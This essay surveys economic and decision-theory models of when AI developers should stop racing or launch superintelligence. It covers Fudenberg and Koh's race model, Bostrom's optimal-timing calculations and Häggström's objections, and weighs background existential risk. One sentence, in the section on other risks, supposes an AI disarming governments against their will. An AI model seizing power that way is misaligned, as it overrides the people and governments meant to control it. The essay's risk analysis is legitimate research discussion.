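A firm deciding whether to continue development compares the growth rate of its future profits with the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives. Suppose further development raises future profits at a rate of 50% a year and the hazard is 20% a year. A disaster would destroy everything the firm would have earned, so the hazard lowers its expected future profits at a rate of 20% a year. The gain is larger, so the firm continues. If the hazard were 60%, the firm would stop, provided that its rival did too.

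Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to find a ceiling on how far the technology goes if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At the ceiling, the two firms are level and going on is no longer worth the hazard for either, even if the other's technology stays where it is. If one firm stops there, its rival sees this and stops too, because it has no reason to go on alone. Each firm knows that its rival will stop as soon as it does, so neither goes past the ceiling.

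The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that an advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from progress, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. In every equilibrium, either both firms stop together at the ceiling, or they stop at different times and the later one stops before reaching it.

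In one example, a firm's prize grows at 30% a year as its technology improves. When two firms are level, each also gains market share at 50% a year by moving ahead of the other, so the total gain from continuing is 80% a year. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The table treats the model's unit of time as a year and shows the total hazard accumulated by each stopping point.

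| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| No contest for market share | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound, where a monopolist stops | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this kind of contest, both firms reach the ceiling. Perfect observation prevents an endless race, but the firms still run a 78% risk before they want to stop. Fiercer competition for market share raises the ceiling, and a higher hazard lowers it.

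### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose instead that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the rival keeps improving, so the firm that stopped loses ground, and the disaster can still happen. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to happen eventually. There are still equilibria in which both firms stop, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

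If news travels quickly, a firm loses little by stopping first, but each firm would still rather stop second. The second firm to stop gains the extra profit it earns before it learns that its rival has stopped, which is small when the delay in news is short. Meanwhile, both firms lose value for as long as both keep going. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if news travels fast enough and some long-run conditions hold, the technology's average overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

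Their main numerical case shows how much delay is tolerable. A firm's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. The firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. The hazard rate of disaster is 100% a year, so a continuing race lasts one year on average before disaster. The table gives the value of each course of action to a firm, in multiples of its current annual profit.

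| | The rival stops now | The rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Never stop | 1.67 | 1.18 |

This is the same stag hunt with a much larger reward for a joint stop. If each firm knows that the other is rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only when news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Firms would almost certainly notice sooner, so with these numbers, slow news alone is a weak reason to expect an endless race.

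### Trust, and why better monitoring can first do harm

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is rational with probability *p* and otherwise "crazy", which in their model means that it never stops. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, *ℓ* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and obtain different results at three levels of trust:

- **Low:** no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
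- **Intermediate:** an immediate stop by all rational firms is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever.
- **High:** two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most (*ℓ*\*/*ℓ*)², where *ℓ*\* is the level of trust at which it becomes worthwhile to stop first. Doubling the odds cuts this limit to a quarter.

How much a firm must trust its rival before stopping depends on how quickly news travels. The next table uses the same figures for profits and hazard, with odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational (a probability of about 8%). "Stop together" means both firms plan to stop today if they are rational. "Wait for proof" means breaking that plan and racing until the firm learns that its rival has stopped. "Stop first" means stopping while a rational rival is still waiting for proof.

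| Average delay of news | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If proof takes three years to arrive, a firm that waits for it faces the hazard for a long time, so a rational firm keeps to a joint plan to stop. If the delay is only one year, waiting exposes the firm to less of the hazard and is worth more than stopping. Each firm would then wait for the other, and the plan would fail. Neither would stop first, because that is still worth less than racing forever. Faster news therefore rules out the joint stop, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

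With a three-month delay, waiting for proof is even more tempting, but a rational rival would now follow so soon that stopping first is worth more than racing forever. One firm can therefore stop and the other follow. However, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is 56%, so success is not guaranteed.

In this example, faster news does harm only when trust in the rival's rationality falls within a narrow range. If the rival is more than about 12% likely to be rational, faster news never makes racing the only equilibrium. If the rival is less than about 5% likely to be rational, stopping isn't worthwhile however fast news travels. These probabilities are low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. Even if stopping is the better bet, a firm that stops when its rival is 8% likely to be rational faces a 92% chance that the rival goes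 on until disaster strikes.

### Whether a rival would match a stop

The argument about a less cautious rival assumes that the rival will not slow down in response. In these models, the rival's response depends on conditions that can change. It will probably continue if it expects to gain more than it risks, if it cannot tell that the developer has stopped, or if it thinks the developer may be hiding something. But if it fears the hazard and can quickly confirm the stop, it has a self-interested reason to stop too.

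A developer that wants others to match its stop should therefore make that stop easy to verify. Evaluators with the kind of access that Amodei and Altman have promised could help, if they were free to tell competitors what they saw. A modest improvement in monitoring carries some danger, though, because it can encourage each side to wait for the other, as the one-year row shows.

Maximin ignores how likely the rival is to follow and how soon. If the rival might never stop, the worst result is 0.74 for stopping and 1.18 for racing, so maximin recommends racing even if the rival is 99% likely to follow within a day. Maxmin expected utility does take into account how likely the rival is to be rational. With a three-month delay and a rational rival that waits for proof, it favours stopping first over racing forever if the lowest admissible probability that the rival is rational is above about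 6%.

### What the models leave out

Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Fudenberg and Koh include a rival that is inherently less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on how advanced the leading system is, not on who built it, so even the "crazy" firm that refuses to stop builds systems no more dangerous than anyone else's at the same level. The models can therefore show whether a rival would also stop, but not how much worse it would be if that rival led.

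The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, although forecasts of AI catastrophe differ enormously. In the main numerical case, a firm that put the hazard at 40% a year instead of 100% would expect to gain more than it risked and would never stop. Its rival could not tell it from a crazy firm. Better monitoring could show that the firm was still racing but would not persuade it to stop, so evidence about the danger may matter more than trust when firms disagree about the hazard.

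*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how much the benefit of coordination depends on the assumed danger of racing. Its model of three companies starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, and coordination lowers this by 69 percentage points. If the chance is only 25%, coordination lowers it by 21 points. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 10%, though for advanced AI in general and not for an all-out race.

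Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of news as fixed, but the race may affect it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and make it harder for competitors to cooperate on safety research. So a race could destroy the conditions that would have let the firms stop.

Firms in these models also stop for good, whereas the companies that paused in 2026 resumed or planned to. If a firm can start again, the ceiling no longer holds, because threats to resume can sustain a longer race. The same threats can support an earlier stop, since each firm knows that if it cheats, the other will start again.

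Advanced systems may also remain dangerous after both firms stop developing them. Stopping then keeps the hazard from growing but doesn't remove it. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this case, a severe but constant hazard cannot stop the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

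The firms in *Racing to Ruin* care only about their own profits, so they count a disaster as a loss of future earnings and ignore the lives of everyone else. A government that counted those lives would want to stop well before the ceiling, even if the firms could see each other perfectly and trusted each other completely.

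## Deaths that faster medical progress might prevent

A government that counts everyone's lives must also count the people who die while AI is delayed. Bostrom puts the world's deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of them, even a short delay would lead to a great many deaths.

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient has advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but it accumulates, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. An operation could kill the patient immediately or bring many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon might make sense, but the disease could kill the patient first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, but humanity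 is not safe without superintelligence.

His calculations use the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision.

### Where the figure of 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes people would have 40 years left on average, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that level, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

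If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This is a break-even point for average lifespan and not a level of risk that Bostrom recommends. It is so high because 1,400 is 35 times 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the figure would be 67%.

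### Finding the best time to launch

A patient can postpone an operation, and superintelligence may likewise become safer with more research. Bostrom's next model looks for the best time to launch, using four quantities:

- *m*0 is a living person's yearly probability of dying before the launch. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*1 is the same probability after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400.
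- *p*0 is the launch risk, the probability that superintelligence causes extinction if developers launch it now.
- *r* is safety progress, the continuous yearly rate at which launch risk falls during the wait. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

After *t* years, launch risk has fallen to *p*0 e^(−*rt*). The life expectancy of people alive today is then

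*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*0 *t*))/*m*0 + e^(−*m*0 *t*) × (1 − *p*0 e^(−*rt*))/*m*1.

The first term is the average time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

The best *t* is the point at which waiting a little longer gains as much life expectancy as it loses. Suppose launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Safety progress then adds to life expectancy at a rate of about 74 years per year of waiting, because each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years. Deaths during the wait subtract only about 17.5 years, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 18.6%, safety progress adds 27.5 years. Including the year that people live through while waiting, the gain is 28.5 years, which equals the loss from deaths.

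In general, gains and losses balance when launch risk has fallen to (*m*0 − *m*1)/(*m*0 + *r*). Setting *p*0 e^(−*rt*) equal to this and solving for *t* gives Bostrom's timing rule:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*0(*m*0 + *r*)/(*m*0 − *m*1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 0.7 years when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. After either wait, the launch would still carry an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

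The table gives the best waits that Bostrom calculates for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk now 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

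Both very slow and very fast safety progress shorten the wait. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching is best at any risk below about 69%. If it falls by 90% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 1%, but that takes less than two years. The longest waits come at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but still takes a long time.

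The model's estimate of deaths during a short wait is too high, because everyone in it has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies that only about 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Most people alive today have several decades left, and their risk of death is concentrated at the end. If we put 0.8% into the formula, launching becomes best once the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 18.6%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 20% grows from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait lies somewhere between the two figures. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

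### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

The basic model values a year of life in the distant future as much as one lived now. Many people care less about distant years, so Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year. The 1,400 years after a successful launch are then worth only about 33 present years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%.

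Next he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he assumes that extra years are worth less as lives get longer, since few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Each row of the table below adds one change to the row above it, and launch risk falls by 10% a year in every row.

| Version of the model | Launch risk now 20% | 50% | 80% |
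|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Distant years count less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value in long lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A better life after launch shortens the wait, but even if that life were infinitely good, a 50% launch risk would still justify waiting more than three and a half years at this rate of progress and discounting, because waiting improves the chance of reaching it. Discounting lengthens the wait when superintelligence only extends life, but shortens it when life afterwards would be much better, since impatient people want to reach that life sooner.

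The last version is the most cautious about gambling with a life, but still not very cautious. Bostrom sets its level of caution using a typical estimate from health economics, which implies that a person would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death for a chance to double the discounted value of her remaining life. If launching now would carry a 50% risk of extinction, the best choice in the model is still to launch later, at a risk of about 21%.

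### Why the best pause may come late

In the scenarios so far, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks safety progress would be fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study that system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easiest problems, which would happen soon. In one scenario, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that.

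Under these assumptions, the risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. If the system already exists, the best pause is 3.6 months for a launch risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. All three pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes progress slows, so they depend heavily on a schedule he chose for illustration.

The same schedule can make it worth hurrying to build the system before pausing. Suppose the system would normally be ready in five years, with launch risk falling by 5% a year until then. If the risk is 50% now, the model's best plan is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come 3.7 years earlier than it would without hurrying or pausing. Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" describes this plan. If the risk is 80% now, hurrying no longer helps, and the best plan is to take the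 full five years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

He also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can launch sooner when the results are good. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

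Amodei claims that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about later AI, which fits the idea of a late pause. But a developer that hurries must still be able to stop later. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is currently a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably need rivals' cooperation. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire.

### The worst case for people who will die anyway

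All these results concern averages, but maximin compares only worst outcomes. For someone who will die whatever anyone decides, the worst outcome of both launching and waiting is death, so maximin ranks the two equally despite the possibility of living another 1,400 years.

For any one person, the worst outcome of either launching AI now or waiting is death, so maximin can rank the two options only by how soon death could come. A failed launch could kill her today, but so could a stroke or a car crash during the delay, so the options are nearly tied. If we compare outcomes for everyone alive, the worst outcome of launching now is that they all die today. The worst outcome of waiting is milder, unless some other disaster could kill everyone just as soon. The surgery comparison is therefore a poor argument for speed under maximin, although it does show that waiting is not safe for each individual.

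The tie also disappears if some outcomes are worse than death. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum post summarising the paper, criticises it for ignoring such outcomes and gives an example the public could easily imagine, a permanent victory for one's political enemies. Maximin would favour waiting if a launch could lead to such an outcome and waiting could not, but the tie would return if a rival's launch during the wait could also lead to it.

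Maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest expected value across the possible cases, can use Bostrom's model, unlike maximin. Suppose launch risk is 50%, but nobody knows whether it would fall by 1% or 10% a year. Launching now gives people 700 more years on average. Waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910 if risk falls by 10% a year, but only about 610 if it falls by 1%. No other wait does better than 700 in the 1% case, so the rule favours launching now, and pessimism about safety research is again a reason for speed.

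### How much of the medicine needs superintelligence

In his calculations, Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would almost immediately cut yearly mortality to a thirty-fifth of its present level. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* points out this assumption but accepts it. Häggström also accepts it in *Full speed ahead!*, an otherwise hostile reply that calls the prospects for radical life extension excellent if the AI shares human goals.

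Häggström also describes Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, whose central idea is that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Even if this forecast by the head of an AI company is right, the treatments would arrive over ten years, during which about 620 million people would die at the present rate. A century of progress would not necessarily stop ageing either, since the past century of medicine greatly reduced early deaths without doing so.

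Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because many treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. But the same obstacles would delay treatments that a superintelligence invented, unless it could predict a drug's effects well enough to replace trials, or unless regulators agreed to shorten them. Even if AI found promising drugs in days, a trial would still have to last long enough for benefits and side effects to appear, which could take many years for drugs against ageing.

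The next table shows how the best wait changes if we alter one assumption at a time in Bostrom's basic model, with launch risk again falling by 10% a year.

| Assumption | Launch risk now 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Treatments arrive 20 years after the launch | 0.8 years | 9.5 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
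| Other medicine has already halved mortality | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |

Slow trials alone barely change how long it is best to wait before launch. If treatments arrive 20 years after the launch, delaying the launch by a year still delays them by a year, and people who would have lived just long enough to receive them will die. Slow trials matter more to someone who discounts the future. At a 3% discount rate and a 50% launch risk, a 20-year lag lengthens the best wait from 11.3 to 18.5 years.

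The progress medicine could make without superintelligence matters more. Halving mortality by other means would lengthen the best wait by about six years, because fewer people would die during it. Bostrom accepts this point and writes that it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could still expect to see the launch. He considers such breakthroughs more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he gives no probability for them. In his main tables, he assumes that mortality stays constant until the launch.

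How many deaths are attributable to a slowdown also depends on what it restricts. If a government limits only the most capable new systems, companies can still use existing AI to design drugs, and trials already under way can continue, so deaths that those drugs could prevent are not attributable to the slowdown. Many of those deaths would be attributable to a much broader ban on AI research.

The claim that delay would lead to more deaths is therefore easier to defend than any particular number of deaths, because it requires only that advanced AI would bring some life-saving treatments sooner. The 1,400-year figure holds only if superintelligence would almost eliminate death from ageing for nearly everyone, and if no other medicine would come close to doing so in the meantime.

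### Whether the patient has agreed to the operation

Häggström was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, so he has more to lose from slow medical progress than most younger critics. He still calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One of his main objections is that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of the people it puts at risk. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

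An opponent could reply that nobody has asked dying patients whether they consent to a delay. Doctors, however, need consent to operate but not to leave a patient alone. This distinction supports Häggström when developers want to impose a new risk on everyone. It gives less support to a ban that also stops patients from using treatments they want. A majority vote would not settle whether the majority may risk everyone else's lives.

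Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live rather than what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, but it suggests that Bostrom's calculations differ greatly from ordinary attitudes to risk. Someone could answer that people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he rejects it when pursuing longer lives means a high risk of killing everyone.

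Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for others on when they want AI launched roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, while he also cares about future generations.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum raised similar objections. One pointed out that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The commenter also thought the surgery comparison left the decision to a utilitarian planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient can still make the final decision while benefiting from an analysis of the options. He added that AI might help people understand their world, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate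 analysis, which he had left for future work.

Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality. Under Bostrom's simplest model, a gamble is worth taking only if its chance of success is at least about 3%. That excludes the most tenuous gambles, but one with a 5% chance would have qualified, and if it had failed, nobody alive today would exist.

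Häggström's most personal charge is that Bostrom has given himself deniability, because he can publish calculations that favour speed and then disown them as the consequences of one moral view. In the forum, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to study one part at a time. He also conceded that people might quote the paper misleadingly. Bostrom warns in the paper that its models do not support any particular policy on their own. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means that neither the 97% figure nor the timing rule is a sufficient reason to hurry.

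Bostrom notes that launch risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His basic model therefore rates a launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone the same as one that is certain to kill a random fifth of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would probably be horrified by the second launch, and many would consider the first even worse because it could leave nobody alive. The model doesn't account for either reaction because it calculates only average lifespan.

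*Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* likewise criticises the paper for discounting people's concern for the survival of the species, apart from their own and their families' lives. This concern can justify a much longer wait. If launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, reducing it to 1% takes 37 years. In the basic model, a wait that long gives a life expectancy of about 570 years, compared with 910 for a launch after 9.4 years, and only about 40% of people alive today would live to see the launch.

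## Other existential risks that continue while AI waits

Even if the survival of humanity matters most, waiting until superintelligence is almost perfectly safe may not be the best choice, because humanity could die out during the wait from a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or something nobody has foreseen. An earlier superintelligence might have prevented that extinction.

State risk is the danger of remaining in a condition. It accumulates with time, so a world with nuclear weapons is more likely to have destroyed itself after a hundred years than after ten. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the danger of moving from one condition to another, and humanity faces it once. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to the risks of mountain climbing, which come from both each day spent at high altitude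 and each stretch climbed. Launch risk is a transition risk. Delay lowers it if safety research makes progress, but adds to the state risk from other sources.

### The delay that gives humanity the best chance

The simplest timing model goes back to Binder (2021), whose central condition Gan also uses. Developers can launch a superintelligence whenever they like. A successful launch secures humanity's future, and a failed one causes extinction. Until then, humanity faces a background extinction hazard *h*, the yearly probability of extinction from causes that successful advanced AI would remove. If launch risk is *p*0 now and falls at the rate *r*, the chance of reaching a secure future after a wait of *t* years is

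*W*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*0 e^(−*rt*)).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds.

Call the launch risk at any moment *p*. Waiting a little longer lowers it at the rate *r* × *p*. The cost of waiting is *h* × (1 − *p*), because dying of something else makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. The two are equal when *p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*). Solving for *t* as in Bostrom's model gives the best delay:

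*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*0(*h* + *r*)/*h*].

Launching now is again best if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom's rule for existing people has the same form, but uses a living person's chance of dying instead of humanity's. His figure of 2.5% a year is far higher than most estimates of *h*, so the waits he calculates are much shorter.

The table assumes that launch risk falls by 10% of its current level each year.

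| Background hazard per year | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Best wait if launch risk is 5% now | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | launch now | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 38 years | 51 years | 59 years |

With a launch risk of 20% and a background hazard of 0.1%, waiting 29 years raises the chance of a secure future from 80% to 96%. Most of the benefit comes early. With a hazard of only 0.01%, the best wait is 51 years, but the last 22 of those years add only 0.6 percentage points.

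If the background hazard never falls, humanity will eventually die out unless someone launches AI, so even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching. But this is a weak reason to hurry, because at a hazard of 0.01% a year, extinction would take 10,000 years on average.

A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, while humanity's chance is 0.1%, it will be willing to launch AI at a risk of up to 8.7% instead of 0.9%. Publishing a new safety technique could then backfire by making a launch just safe enough to tempt such a government before more careful developers could reduce the risk further.

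### What the other risks add up to

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares how much each year of delay would reduce AI risk with how much risk it would add from other causes. He guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. For the other risks, he used estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The last column below applies the formula to each risk separately, with launch risk at 20% and falling by 10% a year.

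| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate per century | Equivalent per year | Best wait if AI would remove only this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 94 years |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 94 years |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 73 years |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 73 years |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 73 years |
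| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% | 39 years |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% | 39 years |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% | 44 years |

McAleese treats the first five as state risks. Together they total about 0.003% a year, roughly a three-hundredth of his yearly safety gain. If they were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could postpone superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

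The last three rows are transition risks from technologies such as synthetic biology. They add up to about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that speeding AI up might reduce total risk if these dangers are growing or are greater than the danger from AI. But whether delay helps depends on how much risk each year of it adds, not on the totals. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.09% a year, less than a tenth of his safety gain. If the whole 8% fell within a single decade, it would be about 0.9% a year, and a delay through that decade would gain almost nothing.

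The order in which dangerous technologies arrive also matters. If superintelligence came first, it might guide humanity safely through the others, whereas if it came last, humanity would have to survive each of them unaided and then face the risks from AI as well. Hurrying AI so that it comes first would leave less time to make it safe, so McAleese prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

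Only the natural risks have a long record. From past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year (cited in Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). Ord's figure for natural risks is consistent with this. His other figures are informed judgments, and they cover all existential catastrophes, not just extinction. For all human-made risks together, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a much-cited figure of 0.1% a year from the economist Nicholas Stern. That is about 30 times McAleese's total for the state risks, but close to the total for all eight rows. Nobody can check either figure against past cases.

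Advanced AI could reduce some of these risks more than others. It might detect outbreaks sooner and speed up vaccine development, which matters because engineered pandemics are among the largest risks in the table. Deflecting asteroids would help little, since that risk is already tiny. Nuclear weapons will remain until governments give them up. AI could help verify a disarmament treaty, but an AI that disarmed governments against their will would be seizing the kind of power that people fear. Nobody can say whether AI would remove the unforeseen risks.

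*h* includes only the part of the hazard that a successful launch would remove, because the rest continues with or without a launch. If AI would remove half of a 0.1% hazard, the best wait is 36 years instead of 29. If it would remove none, concern for survival gives no reason to launch.

### Guarding against the worst case on both sides

Maximin can't help choose how long to wait, because both launching and waiting could end in extinction. Maxmin expected utility can, if the decision-maker counts survival as 1 and extinction as 0 and sets limits on launch risk (*p*0), the rate of safety progress (*r*) and the background hazard (*h*). For any wait, survival is least likely when launch risk and the background hazard are highest and safety progress is slowest. If she allows every combination within her limits, she can therefore put those three values into the formula. The limits below are invented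 for illustration.

| Highest launch risk now | Slowest safety progress | Highest background hazard per year | Best wait | Lowest chance of survival with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 1% | 22 years | 67% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.01% | 110 years | 99% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1% | launch now | 90% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 1% | launch now | 50% |

In the first row, the decision-maker is pessimistic about everything and waits 22 years. If she becomes confident that the background hazard is at most 0.01%, she waits 110 years. If she instead becomes confident that launch risk is at most 10%, she launches immediately. So the rule favours delay or speed depending on which danger has the worse upper limit, and applying it only to AI or only to pandemics gives a one-sided answer.

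The last row differs from the first only in its more pessimistic assumption about safety research. Under that assumption, the decision-maker launches immediately, at a 50% risk, because the research doesn't improve her chances faster than the background hazard reduces them.

Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the danger. Gan considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly danger from AI and to delay progress by no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a company's computing power, so the research takes at least about 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so with a year's delay the regulator has 30 months. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes,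 no policy can keep both promises.

A wait of 110 years should not be taken literally, because it depends on the assumptions that safety research keeps progressing at the same rate for more than a century and that no new technology changes the background hazard.

### Whether faster growth shortens a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use state risk to argue for faster technological progress in general. In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level of technology in turn, so the total risk depends on the yearly risk at each level and the time spent there. Suppose the next stage of technology carries a risk of 0.2% a year and will take 50 years to pass through at the present speed. The chance of catastrophe during that stage is 9.5%, but at twice the speed it is 4.9%. If progress stopped halfway,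 the yearly risk would continue indefinitely and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

This argument works only if technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they become more willing to pay for safety. The hazard could therefore follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later declining, as pollution has done in some countries. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion (*γ*) is above 1, so that the total utility people can get from consumption has a ceiling.

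The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, that version assumes consumption causes the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 version answers this objection because its hazard also rises with technology.

Even on their assumptions, the benefit of speed is modest. One simulation starts with a hazard of about 0.1% a year today and gives humanity a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year drops by 13 points over the same period. If both figures were right, ten years of AI safety research would be worth far more than ten years of general progress. They would be about equal only if launch risk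 fell by roughly 0.4% a year.

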